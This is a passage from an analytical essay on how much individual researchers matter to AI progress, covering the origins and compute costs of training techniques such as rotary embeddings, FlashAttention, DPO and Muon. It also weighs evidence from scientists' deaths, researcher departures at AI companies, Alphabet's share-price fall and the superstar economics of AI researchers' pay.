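Rotary position embeddings split each query and key into pairs of numbers and treat each pair as a point on a plane. They rotate each point by an angle proportional to the word's position. If a query at position m turns by mθ and a key at position n turns by nθ, how well they match depends on position only through the difference, (m − n)θ. Attention can therefore use the distance between two words without any extra parameters.

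EleutherAI, a volunteer research group, tested the method, explained it in English and used it in a six-billion-parameter model within a few months. Google adopted it for PaLM in 2022 and Meta for LLaMA in 2023.

Larger organisations then had to adapt it to long texts. Each pair of numbers rotates at a different speed, and in a typical model the slowest pair takes about 54,000 tokens to complete a turn. In 2023 researchers at Meta changed one setting so that the slowest pair takes about 2.6 million tokens, which makes the match between distant words weaken less. Barnett estimates that their experiments used 1.0 × 10²² FLOP, about 100 times as much as Su's. For V4, DeepSeek rotates only the last 64 numbers in each query and key. V4 uses the same stored entry as both key and value, so the values are rotated too, and DeepSeek has to rotate the output back.

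Rotary embeddings may not be essential. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has no position encoding. In *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, Sebastian Raschka writes that it is the first frontier-level model he knows of without one. Most of K3's layers process text in sequence, so they can keep track of order without it. If developers had several workable options, progress depended less on Su than the popularity of his method suggests.

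### FlashAttention

A chip can multiply numbers much faster than it can fetch them from its main memory. Ordinary attention software calculated a score for every pair of tokens, wrote the whole grid of scores to main memory and read it back. For a text of 8,000 tokens, the grid has 64 million scores for each attention head.

In May 2022 Tri Dao and four colleagues, three of them also at Stanford, published FlashAttention, which computes attention without storing the full grid of scores. It splits the grid into blocks that fit in the chip's small, fast memory. Attention has to scale each row of scores to add up to one, and FlashAttention does this without holding the whole row at once by keeping a running total and correcting its earlier results as it goes. It recalculates the scores when they are needed again in training. This takes more arithmetic but less time, and the answer is the same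 apart from rounding.

Five months earlier, Markus Rabe and Charles Staats at Google had published a similar way to save memory, but theirs did not make attention faster. Meta drew on both papers for the first LLaMA.

FlashAttention does not change the calculation, so companies did not need a large training run to check whether it would harm a model. But new chips required new versions. The second version reached only about 35% of the H100's peak speed. In 2024, Dao and co-authors from companies including Meta and Nvidia released a third version that reached up to 75%.

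### Direct preference optimisation

Developers often improve a language model by asking people which of two answers they prefer. The usual method was to train a separate reward model to predict these choices, then use reinforcement learning to make the language model produce answers with higher predicted rewards, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

In May 2023 Rafael Rafailov and five co-authors at Stanford showed that developers could skip the reward model. They proved that the best possible language model under the usual method already implies a reward for each answer. Up to a constant that depends only on the question, the reward is β log[π(y)/π₀(y)], where π(y) is the probability that the model gives answer y, π₀(y) is the original model's probability, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The constant cancels when people compare two answers to the same question.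 Developers can therefore train the language model directly with the loss

−log σ(β log[π(A)/π₀(A)] − β log[π(B)/π₀(B)])

where A is the preferred answer, B is the rejected one, and σ turns a number into a probability. Suppose β is 0.1 and training has made A twice as likely and B half as likely as before. The model then implies only a 53% chance that people prefer A, so training continues to push the two apart.

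The Stanford group tested direct preference optimisation (DPO) on models with up to about six billion parameters. In 2024 Meta used it for Llama 3, which has up to 405 billion, after finding that it worked better than a common reinforcement-learning method and needed less computation. Meta had to leave formatting tokens out of the loss, because they appear in both the preferred and the rejected answers and DPO was raising and lowering their probability at once. It also had to add a term that keeps the preferred answers likely.

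DPO is missing from the table because DeepSeek trained V4 with GRPO. In GRPO, the model answers the same question several times, and training reinforces the answers that score above the group's average. The method suits problems with checkable answers, which have become more important since the first reasoning models.

### Muon

An optimiser uses the gradient, the direction in which the loss changes fastest, to decide how to adjust the parameters. AdamW scales the adjustment for each parameter separately. Muon, which Keller Jordan and his collaborators developed in the NanoGPT speedrun, works on a whole matrix of parameters at a time. A few directions usually dominate the adjustment to a matrix, and Muon makes all the directions about equally strong.

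Doing this exactly would be slow, so Muon repeatedly applies a formula that changes a direction's strength s to

3.4445s − 4.7750s³ + 2.0315s⁵

A direction that starts with a strength of 0.1 has a strength of 0.34 after one step and 0.99 after two. Further steps leave the strength between about 0.7 and 1.2. For V4, DeepSeek uses this formula for eight steps and a different one for two more, which brings the strength very close to 1.

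Jordan announced Muon in a web post rather than a paper. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) cites the post and the code, which a database of journal and conference papers could easily miss.

Moonshot did much of the work of scaling up Muon. Its researchers added weight decay, which steadily shrinks the parameters, and rescaled Muon's adjustments to match the size of AdamW's. *Kimi K2* (2025) reports that attention scores in a test model with 53 billion parameters rose above 1,000, which can make training fail. Moonshot's solution, QK-Clip, shrinks the parameters behind a head's queries and keys whenever the head's largest score exceeds 100. If the score reaches 400, QK-Clip typically halves both sets of parameters, which brings the score back to 100. With this change, Moonshot trained the trillion-parameter K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens without a sudden jump in the loss. DeepSeek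 did not need QK-Clip, because V4's design lets it normalise the queries and keys directly.

*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) lists GLM-4.5 (355 billion parameters) and Arcee's Trinity (400 billion) among the models that use the Muon optimiser. PyTorch now includes it as standard.

Muon's value at scale is less certain than its popularity suggests. Moonshot estimated that Muon needs about half as much computation as AdamW. But when Kaiyue Wen and colleagues at Stanford carefully tuned both in 2025, the advantage of optimisers like Muon fell from a factor of 1.4 for models with 100 million parameters to 1.1 for models with 1.2 billion. *When Does Muon Help Agentic Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) finds that tuning AdamW reduces Muon's advantage, and that the advantage disappears when Muon's adjustments are the same size as AdamW's.

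### How much computation new techniques needed

Barnett's full catalogue covers 36 techniques used in pre-training Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and their predecessors. Nine took negligible computation to develop, mostly because they perform the same calculation more efficiently and need only a short test, though often on many chips.

Many of the other techniques also took little computation to develop. Eight H100 chips running at 40% of their peak speed could repeat all the experiments in the transformer paper in about three and a half hours. The experiments for rotary embeddings would take about eight hours, and those for FlashAttention just over two days. But those for DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention, a 2024 method that compresses stored keys and values, would take about a year and a half. Barnett calculates that researchers could have developed about half of the 36 techniques even if regulators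 had limited them to eight H100s, or to the computation OpenAI used to train GPT-2.

Barnett finds that the computation used to develop new techniques rose about 2.5-fold a year (95% interval 1.9 to 3.4), excluding techniques that used negligible computation. The computation available per dollar grew only about 1.3-fold a year. If the trend continues, the median new technique in 2028 will require 10²⁴ FLOP and the equivalent of 1,000 H100s, which few universities could afford.

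Part of this growth may come from a change in who wrote the papers. DeepSeek and Meta developed seven of the eight techniques dated 2024, and they could experiment with much larger training runs than an outside group could. Barnett also warns that developers tend to cite their own work. Five of the 17 techniques he lists for DeepSeek-V3 came from DeepSeek.

Barnett classes only seven of the 36 techniques as academic. Six of these used a measurable amount of computation, and five of the six needed less than 10²¹ FLOP. Of the 21 industry techniques that used a measurable amount, only four needed so little. Universities therefore contributed mainly where experiments needed little computation. "Industry" also includes companies that were not building frontier models, such as Zhuiyi and the chip designer Graphcore. Adding four techniques from such companies to the seven academic ones makes 11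 of 36. That is still a smaller share than in the V4 table, which leaves out methods for dividing training among many chips. Nearly all of those methods came from industry.

### What a list of successes leaves out

Barnett's catalogue and the V4 table include only techniques that developers adopted, so they cannot show how often outsiders succeed. Suppose 10,000 projects outside large companies produced five adopted techniques in total, and 500 projects inside large companies also produced five. The two groups would look equally important, but an inside project would have been 20 times as likely to succeed.

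Many new techniques fail. "Descending through a Crowded Valley" (2021), by Robin Schmidt and colleagues, listed more than a hundred published optimisers and tested 15 popular ones. None was clearly best across all the tasks. That same year, Sharan Narang and colleagues at Google tested many published changes to the transformer, and most did not help much. Most of those that did were either minor or developed in the same code that Narang's team used. An outsider's idea may therefore fail at a large company partly because it depended on details of the outsider's code.

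Counting only successes also distorts the adoption times. A technique from 2024 that takes seven years to spread, as mixture of experts did, cannot appear in the table yet, so its 2024 entries are all techniques that spread quickly. They seem to have taken about a year, compared with about three years for RMSNorm and SwiGLU.

Secrecy creates a different bias. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 omitted the model's architecture and training method, and Barnett's catalogue excludes closed models. If a company had privately invented something like Muon in 2022, Jordan's group would still get the credit in the table. Published records therefore probably exaggerate the outsiders' share of all good ideas. They may also leave out some of the outsiders' influence, because closed companies rarely disclose which public techniques they use.

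More of the work may be moving inside companies, judging by Moonshot's models. K2 took its attention design from DeepSeek and its optimiser from Jordan's group. Moonshot's announcement of K3, Kimi (2026), describes the company's own methods for attention, residual connections, activation and balancing experts, along with a version of Muon that treats each attention head separately. Moonshot says that these structural changes, together with better data and training recipes, made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as K2. But K3's main attention method extends earlier work by Songlin Yang, then a student at MIT, and two researchers at Nvidia. Yang also co-wrote Moonshot's paper on the method. And 24 of K3's 93 layers still use a form of DeepSeek's latent attention, according to Kimi's model card.

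Having an idea is also different from showing that it works at scale. One run of the speedrun with Muon cost about $10 in chip time, whereas training K2 took roughly a million times as much computation. Ideas from large companies can also need changes to work at scale. ByteDance proposed hyper-connections, which replace the single path around each layer with several paths and let the network learn how to mix them. When DeepSeek stacked many of these layers, training often became unstable, so DeepSeek had to restrict the mixing to keep it from amplifying the signal.

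These cases show that outsiders can find valuable ideas when testing them takes few resources, but they don't show that companies would otherwise have lacked those ideas for long. Google researchers had published a close precursor in three of the four cases. One was Rabe and Staats's work on attention. Google researchers also described a way to train on preferences without reinforcement learning earlier in the same month as DPO, and they helped develop Shampoo, an optimiser closely related to Muon, in 2018. The gap between Shampoo and Muon is the strongest evidence that outsiders were needed, because six years passed before Jordan's group turned a similar idea into an optimiser that many developers wanted to use.

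## What happened when leading researchers left or died

The most direct way to learn how much a field depended on a researcher is to see how it does without them. Deaths make this possible, as did the mass dismissals of scientists in Germany in the 1930s. Resignations look similar but are much harder to interpret.

An unexpected death is usually unrelated to how well the scientist's research was going, so economists can estimate its effect by comparing the scientist's colleagues with the colleagues of similar scientists who lived. The usual method, difference-in-differences, compares changes in the two groups' output instead of levels. If the first group's output falls by 10% after the death and the second group's falls by 4% over the same years, the death accounts for about six percentage points of the first group's decline. This assumes that both groups' output would otherwise have changed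 by the same percentage.

Researchers choose when to resign, and if they leave because a project is failing, it will probably do badly afterwards whether or not they were important to it. They also keep working in the field. Economists at Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute date the shift of AI research from universities to companies to 2013, when Geoffrey Hinton and two of his graduate students moved from Toronto to Google. The three continued their research there, and may have achieved more with Google's computers.

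Even when a scientist dies, the field keeps everything they had already published or taught and loses only the work they would have done later. These studies therefore provide little evidence about what would have happened if the scientist had never entered the field.

### Deaths of star scientists

*Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2010) compared the coauthors of 112 eminent life scientists who died early and unexpectedly with the coauthors of similar scientists who were still alive. After a scientist died, the coauthors' quality-adjusted publication rate fell by 5% to 8% and did not recover.

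This is a small loss for each person, but a star can have many coauthors. If 50 people each lose 6% of their output, the total loss equals the output of three of them. The field also loses the papers the star would have written.

Output fell more sharply for coauthors whose research overlapped more with the star's, according to a press release from UC San Diego. They seem to have lost a source of ideas as well as a helpful contact. According to *When 'superstar' scientists die* (2008), MIT's summary of an early draft, the decline appeared only several years after the death. Most of the departures from AI companies that people now argue about are too recent for a decline with the same delay to have appeared.

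### How a field can gain

*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) compared the subfields of 452 star life scientists who died prematurely with matched subfields. After the death, the star's collaborators published less in the subfield, but other scientists published more, by 8.6% on average in the working-paper version. The additional articles were unusually likely to become highly cited, and many came from people new to the subfield.

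Discover's *The Death of a Prominent Scientist Can Actually Help Their Field* reports that the scientist's collaborators published about 20% fewer papers while the field's total rose by about 5%. Both figures can be true if collaborators write about one paper in eight. Out of 1,000 papers, the collaborators' output would fall from 125 to 100 and everyone else's would rise from 875 to 950, for a total of 1,050.

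Few of the dead scientists had edited journals or sat on committees that award grants, according to the economics site ProMarket, so most had no formal power to keep outsiders away. Azoulay and his co-authors think outsiders were reluctant to challenge a leading figure. The newcomers drew on a different scientific literature, so they were not simply finishing the dead scientists' projects.

These stars died after helping to build their subfields, and the newcomers may have had something worth entering only because of that work, so the results don't show that the stars had held science back. The newcomers also presumably did less in the fields they came from, so science as a whole gained less than 5%. But the study does show that a researcher can matter a great deal to close colleagues even when the field has plenty of others ready to take over. Taking over may be harder in frontier AI, because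 a biologist can enter a new subfield with an ordinary grant, while someone with a new approach to training large models needs thousands of chips.

### Losing an ordinary colleague

An inventor's death can reduce collaborators' earnings and patenting even if the inventor was not a star. *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation* (Jaravel, Petkova and Bell, 2018) used tax and patent records for American inventors from 1996 to 2012. It compared the co-inventors of people who died at 60 or younger with the co-inventors of similar people who lived. The age limit comes from the online appendix, and an earlier draft gives the number of deaths as 4,714. Eight years after a death, the co-inventors of those who died earned 4% less than the comparison suggested they would have, and their patents, weighted by citations, were down by 15%.

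Jaravel and colleagues found that the losses after an inventor's death came from close-knit teams, whose members had become more valuable to each other by working together. The main cause was not disruption to the employer, the loss of useful contacts or the loss of a more senior inventor's help.

The 15% fall is larger than the one that followed the death of a star scientist, although these inventors were mostly not famous. The two figures are not directly comparable, because a star's coauthors include people who worked with the star only once. The patent study suggests that a laboratory can lose a lot when someone leaves a close team, even if it immediately hires someone equally good. A large loss after a departure therefore may not mean that the person's talent was rare.

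### Dismissals in Nazi Germany

In April 1933 the new Nazi government began dismissing Jewish and politically unwelcome scientists from German universities. Some departments lost more than half their members, while others lost nobody. Fabian Waldinger's *Peer effects in science* (2012) uses this difference to test whether scientists become less productive when they lose good colleagues. It covers physicists, chemists and mathematicians at all German universities from 1925 to 1938.

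Waldinger found no effect on the people who stayed, even when the colleagues they lost were outstanding. An earlier summary of *Peer Effects in Science* reports two exceptions: professors depended on the quality of their coauthors, wherever those coauthors worked, and doctoral students depended heavily on the quality of their department. The finding about coauthors agrees with the studies of deaths, in which the people whose output fell had worked directly with the person who died.

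A department can decline even if everyone who remains works as well as before. *Bombs, Brains, and Science*, a later paper by Waldinger, compares the dismissals with the Allied bombing of university buildings. Losing 10% of its scientists lowered a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations, compared with 0.05 for losing 10% of its buildings. Departments recovered from the bombing, but the loss of scientists reduced output for decades. The dismissal of stars did the most damage, partly because stars had attracted other good scientists.

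This result suggests that people matter more than equipment, but the ratio is unlikely to hold for AI. A mathematician who lost an office could keep working with pencil and paper, and most laboratory equipment of the 1930s was cheap to replace. A team that lost its computing cluster would have to stop training large models. The finding about attracting others seems more likely to apply to AI, since researchers often choose an employer for the people they will work with.

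### AI professors who joined companies

Gofman and Jin (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship*, studied AI professors who left universities between 2004 and 2018. Students from the universities they left founded fewer AI start-ups and raised less money for them. The effect was statistically significant for departures of tenured professors, deep-learning professors and professors from top universities.

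According to Simon Business School's *The AI brain drain*, the effect was largest for doctoral students and strongest where the professor had left before the students enrolled. One would expect this pattern if the effect came from losing the professor's teaching. It also resembles Waldinger's finding that departments matter more to students than to established professors.

This evidence is weaker than the evidence from deaths because the professors chose to leave. A department that was already falling behind might have lost its best professors and its most ambitious applicants at the same time. Gofman and Jin tested for sudden changes at a university or in its city and concluded that these were unlikely to explain the result. But their study measures start-ups rather than research, and students who did not found a company may have done useful work at someone else's company. It also does not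 count what the professors achieved in industry.

### Departures from OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek

Departures from the leading AI companies have no comparison groups, and many other things changed at the same time as each one.

OpenAI lost an unusual number of senior people in 2024. Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist and one of AlexNet's three authors, left in May. John Schulman, a co-founder who had worked on reinforcement learning, went to Anthropic in August. In September, chief executive Sam Altman confirmed that three more were leaving: chief technology officer Mira Murati, chief research officer Bob McGrew, and Barret Zoph, who ran post-training research. Alec Radford, the first author of the GPT-1 paper, left in December.

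OpenAI's releases did not slow down. The company released a preview of o1 two weeks before Murati's announcement, showed its much stronger successor, o3, in December 2024, and released GPT-5 in August 2025. It would probably have struggled to produce these models if it had depended on any of these six people for each new one.

But their earlier work was still in use. OpenAI listed Sutskever among the foundational contributors to o1, which it released four months after he left. His successor, Jakub Pachocki, had led the development of GPT-4 and had worked with him for years. The releases therefore show that OpenAI could continue without Sutskever once he had helped set its direction and train its staff, but not that it could have reached the same point without him. A company may also keep releasing good models while missing an idea that the person who left would have had, and nobody would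 notice.

Junyang Lin, the technical leader of Alibaba's Qwen models, left in March 2026. Qwen's next few models are a poor test of his importance, because a developer chooses the data, design and staff for a model many months before releasing it. If his departure mattered as the deaths of star scientists did, most of the loss would appear after 2027.

DeepSeek has lost people too, as the credits in its reports confirm. Luo Fuli, a former DeepSeek researcher, joined Xiaomi in 2025 to work on its competing models. But DeepSeek was hiring very quickly, which would have hidden the effect of losing a few researchers. Nobody can tell from the quality of V4.1-Flash whether the company replaced those people easily or would have had a better model if they had stayed.

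### Google's losses in 2026

Noam Shazeer, who co-led Google's Gemini models, announced in June 2026 that he was joining OpenAI (RTTNews, *Gemini AI Project Co-Lead Noam Shazeer Leaves Google To Join OpenAI*, 2026). Asianet Newsable's *Did Google's AI Ambitions Take A Hit Twice In A Week?* reports that he will oversee research on model architecture there. On 19 June, John Jumper said he was moving to Anthropic. Jumper had shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic and Google's parent company, Alphabet, confirmed his move. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left in August.

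Google was having trouble before any of them left. *Defections from Google DeepMind prompt questions about Alphabet’s efforts* (Kahn, 2026) notes that Google's best models often ranked outside the top five on public leaderboards, and that it had not widely released a new frontier model since February. Current and former employees told Kahn the company was bureaucratic and averse to risk. Jumper had been working on AI for programming, an area in which Google had struggled to win business customers, according to former employees cited in NDTV Profit's *Alphabet Stock Tumbles 7% As Second AI Star Exits*. Someone who saw only the departures and Google's position in the summer of 2026 could easily mistake the departures for a cause of Google's trouble rather than an effect.

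Shazeer's career offers a slightly better comparison because he had left Google before. He resigned in 2021 after the company decided not to release a chatbot he had helped build, according to Mint's *Google paid $2.7 billion to rehire AI legend*, and returned in August 2024. Google lagged behind OpenAI while he was away and briefly had the best model in 2025. This timing fits the view that he made a large difference, but Google fell behind again while he was still co-leading Gemini. Google had also merged its two main AI laboratories in 2023 and spent far more on chips, so his return was only one of several possible reasons for the improvement.

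Google had planned to release Gemini 3.5 Pro in June but later shelved it. On 30 September, 9to5Google reported that Google had announced the model's successor, Gemini 4 Argon. Shazeer had left about three months earlier and Dean less than two, so both were probably at Google for much of its development.

### The fall in Alphabet's share price

Investors reacted on Monday 22 June, the first trading day after Jumper's announcement, much sooner than any laboratory could. Hammer (2026) reports in *Google-Schock* that Alphabet's shares closed at $348.78 that day. Quartz had reported during the day that a price of $346.30 was a loss of 5.9%, which implies a previous close of about $368 and a fall of 5.2% by the end of the day.

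Hammer cites a Dow Jones Market Data estimate that the company lost $225 billion in value. IBTimes UK's *Google Loses Top AI Talent to Rivals* gives $264 billion, but that would require a fall of about 6%, so the figure probably reflects a price from earlier in the day.

The fall in Alphabet's share price doesn't by itself show how much investors valued the two researchers, because other large technology companies also fell that Monday. An event study, the standard way to measure such effects, subtracts the change that investors would have expected without the news. At their lowest points, Alphabet was down 7.2%, Amazon 5%, and Meta and Microsoft more than 3% each, while an index of the seven largest technology companies was down 2.2%. NDTV Profit reported that, according to the analyst Gil Luria, investors were selling the companies that buy AI computing and buying those that supply it.

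Amazon, Meta and Microsoft thus fell on average about half as much as Alphabet, and the index fell about 30% as much. If the same proportions held at the close, between $110 billion and $160 billion of the loss was specific to Alphabet. The range is rough because the shares may have reached their lowest points at different times.

Some of this remainder had nothing to do with the researchers. Fortune reported in a headline that SpaceX had lost $400 billion in value. Alphabet owned nearly 5% of SpaceX, so its stake would have lost at most about $20 billion. A California legal decision about the design of online platforms also contributed to the fall in Alphabet's shares, according to a weaker source, InvestingCube's *Alphabet Stock Is Flashing Red. But Is the "Brain Drain" Sentiment Justified?* (2026).

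Investors already had other worries. Financial Express' *Why Google lost $270 bn in a day* (2026) puts Alphabet's planned capital spending for 2026 at $180 billion to $190 billion, and reports that its free cash flow in the first quarter fell by 47% from a year earlier. The day before the fall, the *Wall Street Journal* published an interview in which Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, suggested that AI models were becoming interchangeable. Alphabet's shares had already dropped about 10% from their record high in May. The spending figures were already public that Monday, but they may have made investors quicker to sell on bad news.

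The timing also suggests that the share price didn't measure what each researcher was worth. Investors had all of Thursday 18 June to react to Shazeer's move before American markets closed for a holiday on Friday. Yet Morningstar's *Alphabet* puts the fall over the whole week at "more than 5%", about as much as Monday's alone. Shazeer's departure by itself therefore seems to have moved the price very little, although he helped to run Google's main AI project and Jumper was best known for work on proteins. A second departure within days probably mattered because it looked like part of a pattern.

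If so, the price also reflected departures that had not happened yet. Suppose investors had expected Google to lose two leading researchers a year and now expected it to lose six. The shares would fall by the expected loss from four extra departures a year for many years, even though only two people had left. Two days later the shares dropped again during trading, after reports that Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel were also planning to join Anthropic, according to Sina's *谷歌再传两名关键员工将离职* (2026). Both had worked on AlphaFold with Jumper. Losing several members of one team could harm Google more than losing as many unconnected people, if the findings about close-knit teams of inventors apply here.

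Investors can also learn about a company's prospects from a departure. Kahn, who had interviewed Jumper many times, doubted that he would have left unless he thought Anthropic offered better opportunities for science. Suppose that losing Jumper's work would cost Alphabet 0.5% of its value, but that his decision also raises investors' estimate of the chance that Google falls permanently behind from 20% to 30%. If falling behind would cost 40% of the company's value, the shares should drop by another 4%. Eight ninths of the total fall would then come from what investors inferred from his decision rather than from the loss of his work. In May 2025, when no researcher had left, Alphabet's shares had fallen even further in one day after an Apple executive testified that Google searches in Apple's browser had declined.

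Morningstar, however, kept its fair value estimate at $433 a share, arguing that Google still had its chips, data centres and widely used products. Google also reportedly paid $2.7 billion in the deal that brought Shazeer back, only about an eightieth of the market value it lost on 22 June.

Even a perfect event study would measure only what Alphabet's shareholders lost. Part of that loss is a gain for OpenAI and Anthropic. Some of the gain may return to Alphabet, because Anthropic buys computing from Google. If Jumper achieves as much at Anthropic as he would have at Google, his move could shift billions of dollars between companies without changing the pace of AI progress.

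## Pay and acquisitions as evidence of researchers' value

A company that hires a researcher has to put a price on one person, whereas a share price covers the whole business. Since 2025 some of these prices have reportedly exceeded $100 million. An employer that pays one researcher $100 million when it could hire another for $1 million expects to gain at least the $99 million difference. This doesn't mean the first researcher contributes a hundred times as much, because the gain can be large even when the two are almost equally good, and it may come from something other than research.

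### What companies have paid

In this table, "filed" means the company gave the figure to a regulator, and "reported" means journalists published it without the company's confirmation.

| Payment or valuation | Amount | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Google's purchase of DeepMind, 2014 | $400–650 million | Reported |
| Google's deal with Character.AI, 2024 | about $2.7 billion | Deal confirmed, price reported |
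| Meta's 49% stake in Scale AI, 2025 | $14.3 billion | Confirmed |
| Meta's offers to senior researchers and executives, 2025 | Hundreds of millions of dollars, rarely up to $1 billion | Reported |
| OpenAI's stock pay, 2025 | about $1.5 million per employee | Reported, from figures given to investors |
| Safe Superintelligence's valuation, 2025 | about $32 billion | Reported |
| Thinking Machines Lab's valuation soon after its launch | over $5 billion | Reported |
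| Anthropic's stock pay, first half of 2026 | $2.2 billion | Filed |
| Pay of Anthropic's chief executive, 2025 | $18.0 million | Filed |

Meta paid $14.3 billion for a stake in Scale AI, which prepares data for training models, and recruited Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, for its "superintelligence" team (O'Brien, 2025, *Meta ramps up AI efforts by paying $14.3 billion*). The price is consistent with VectorShift's summary of Meta's results, which lists $15.1 billion of such investments in that quarter, including Scale. Besides Wang, Meta got non-voting shares in a working business, and Scale planned to pass some of the money to its shareholders, according to *Meta Befriends Scale AI*. If those shares were worth 70% of what Meta paid, the other $4.3 billion was the price of Wang and whatever else Meta gained from the deal.

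Microsoft, Amazon and Google had made similar deals in 2024 with Inflection AI, Adept AI and Character.AI. These are often called acqui-hires, meaning purchases or licensing deals made mainly to obtain a company's staff. Google's deal brought back Noam Shazeer, who left again in 2026. Google also licensed Character.AI's technology and hired some of his colleagues, so the deal's $2.7 billion price is an upper limit on what it paid for him.

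Offers to individuals are the most direct evidence on whether a few people are worth far more than the rest, but they are also the least certain figures. Jacobs, in *OpenAI's employee compensation dwarfs every major tech IPO*, takes them from the *Wall Street Journal*, and Epoch AI calls even the $100 million packages "alleged". Such totals usually cover several years. Euronews (2026) gives Wang's reported terms as a $1 million salary plus $100 million to $150 million in shares over five years, or $21 million to $31 million a year before bonuses.

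OpenAI declined to comment on its average stock pay, but the $1.5 million figure is consistent with its revenue. At that average, about 4,000 employees would have received $6 billion, or 46% of the $13.07 billion in revenue given in TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026). The *Journal* reported the same share. According to Jacobs, OpenAI's average was 34 times the average at 18 other large technology companies in the year before they went public, which implies about $44,000 per employee at those companies. OpenAI's average includes managers and ordinary engineers, so it doesn't show how much more the leading researchers received.

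Anthropic's filings for its stock-market listing in November 2026 are more reliable, but they also don't disclose how the shares are divided among employees (IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*, 2026). The company's stock pay in the first half of 2026 was almost eight times that of a year earlier, and it had another $26.8 billion in stock awards that it had not yet counted as an expense (NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus*). Those awards average roughly $5 million for each of its 5,300 employees.

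Stories about employees' fortunes often combine the pay a company awarded with the later change in its share price. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026) reports that chief executive Dario Amodei received 992,500 options in June 2025 to buy shares at $2.38 each. Anthropic counted them as $4 million of pay. At the listing price of $83, they were worth about $80 million. The twentyfold increase came from investors' view of the whole company, and an engineer with the same options would have gained as much.

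The valuation of a new laboratory partly reflects the value of its researchers, since it has little else at first, but it also reflects a small chance that the company will become much larger. Ilya Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence after leaving OpenAI, and investors valued it at $32 billion before it had a product. Anthropic was valued at $1.5 trillion in its IPO (Khaleej Times, *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation*, 2026). A 2% chance of matching that valuation would be worth $30 billion, ignoring later share sales and the years of waiting. To reach that size, Sutskever's company would still need hundreds of other people and an enormous number of chips.

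### The superstar effect

In 1981 the economist Sherwin Rosen explained how small differences in ability can become large differences in pay, which he called the superstar effect. According to the Minneapolis Fed's *Perfectly competitive superstars*, he observed that leading performers earn far more than those just below them, although most customers can barely tell the two apart.

Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) applies the idea to AI and gives two conditions for it. One person's work must be able to reach a large market, and hiring more people must be a poor substitute for hiring a better one. An actor's film can reach any number of viewers, while a truck driver can drive only one truck. In the United States, an actor at the 90th percentile earns 4.2 times as much as the median actor, compared with 1.4 times for truck drivers. An AI researcher is more like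 the actor, because a better training method improves the model for all its users.

Suppose a company has revenue of $65 billion a year, and one candidate would raise it by 0.2%, or $130 million, more than another would. If the other candidate would accept $1 million a year, the company could pay the better one up to 131 times as much. The real limit is lower, because the extra revenue would not all be profit. The economist Frank makes the same calculation for chief executives. If the better of two finalists would improve annual earnings of $10 billion by 3%, that person is worth $300 million more than the other.

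The same gap in ability is worth more as the company grows. Anthropic's revenue reached an annual rate of $81 billion in October 2026, and 0.2% of that is $162 million. Its revenue per employee rose from $1.4 million to $6.6 million in a year, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, but this doesn't imply that its employees became nearly five times as able.

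Pay can therefore have a much heavier tail than ability. If ability follows a Pareto distribution with tail exponent α, and pay rises with ability to the power k, then pay follows a Pareto distribution with exponent α/k. With α = 3, the top 1% of researchers have 5% of total ability. If pay rises with the square of ability, its exponent is 1.5 and the same people receive 22% of total pay. Someone who sees only pay cannot infer α without knowing k. In his lectures on labour economics, Autor (2026) says more generally that earnings may be far more skewed than the underlying abilities.

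The best data on AI researchers' pay fit this account. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) linked the publications of 42,000 AI researchers to American employment records. Between 2001 and 2021, inflation-adjusted pay at the 99th percentile rose from $595,000 to $1.94 million in industry, but only from $301,000 to $392,000 in universities. These figures exclude unexercised stock options. The market for the best researchers' work certainly grew in those 20 years, but it's hard to believe that their advantage in ability more than tripled. Companies may also have attracted better people as AI became more promising, which would account for some of the rise.

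Akcigit and colleagues also followed individuals who changed jobs. AI researchers who left universities for industry earned 63% more, relative to those who moved between universities. The premium for scientists in general was 23%. A researcher's ability does not suddenly increase with a move, so most of the 63% must come from the new job. Part of it may compensate researchers for losing the freedom to publish, since those who left wrote about 65% fewer papers a year.

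Epoch AI argues that the cause of the pay gap matters for forecasts in which AI systems take over AI research. If a hundredfold gap in pay reflected a hundredfold gap in ability, a system that matched a top researcher would speed up progress far more than one that matched an average researcher. If the superstar effect explains most of the pay gap, the difference between the two systems could be modest.

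### Whether two good researchers can replace one

The superstar effect requires the second condition as well as the first, because a company would not pay one person $100 million if it could get the same result from ten people at $1 million each. Epoch AI argues that AI research meets this condition because laboratories have too few chips to run every promising experiment. In its example, a laboratory can run ten large experiments at a time. A superstar learns something useful from three of them and a very good researcher from two. Adding more very good researchers hardly helps, because they learn from the same two experiments.

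This conclusion depends on the assumption that the very good researchers all learn from the same two experiments. Suppose instead that each has an independent 20% chance of learning from each experiment. Two of them would together learn from 10 × (1 − 0.8²) = 3.6 experiments on average, more than the superstar's three. Even if each learns from exactly two experiments, two of them match the superstar if they have only one experiment in common. People who trained in the same places and read the same papers probably overlap a lot in what they learn, but nobody has measured how much.

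Epoch AI calls the superstar's advantage slight, but three insights are 50% more than two. The example is therefore a better illustration of how hard quality can be to replace than of how a tiny edge produces a huge salary. It also implies that a second superstar who learned from the same three experiments would add nothing. Pay depends on how many comparable people are available, so a high salary may reflect a temporary shortage of people with a particular kind of experience. If many more people gained that experience, pay could fall without anyone becoming worse at research.

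### What else the money buys

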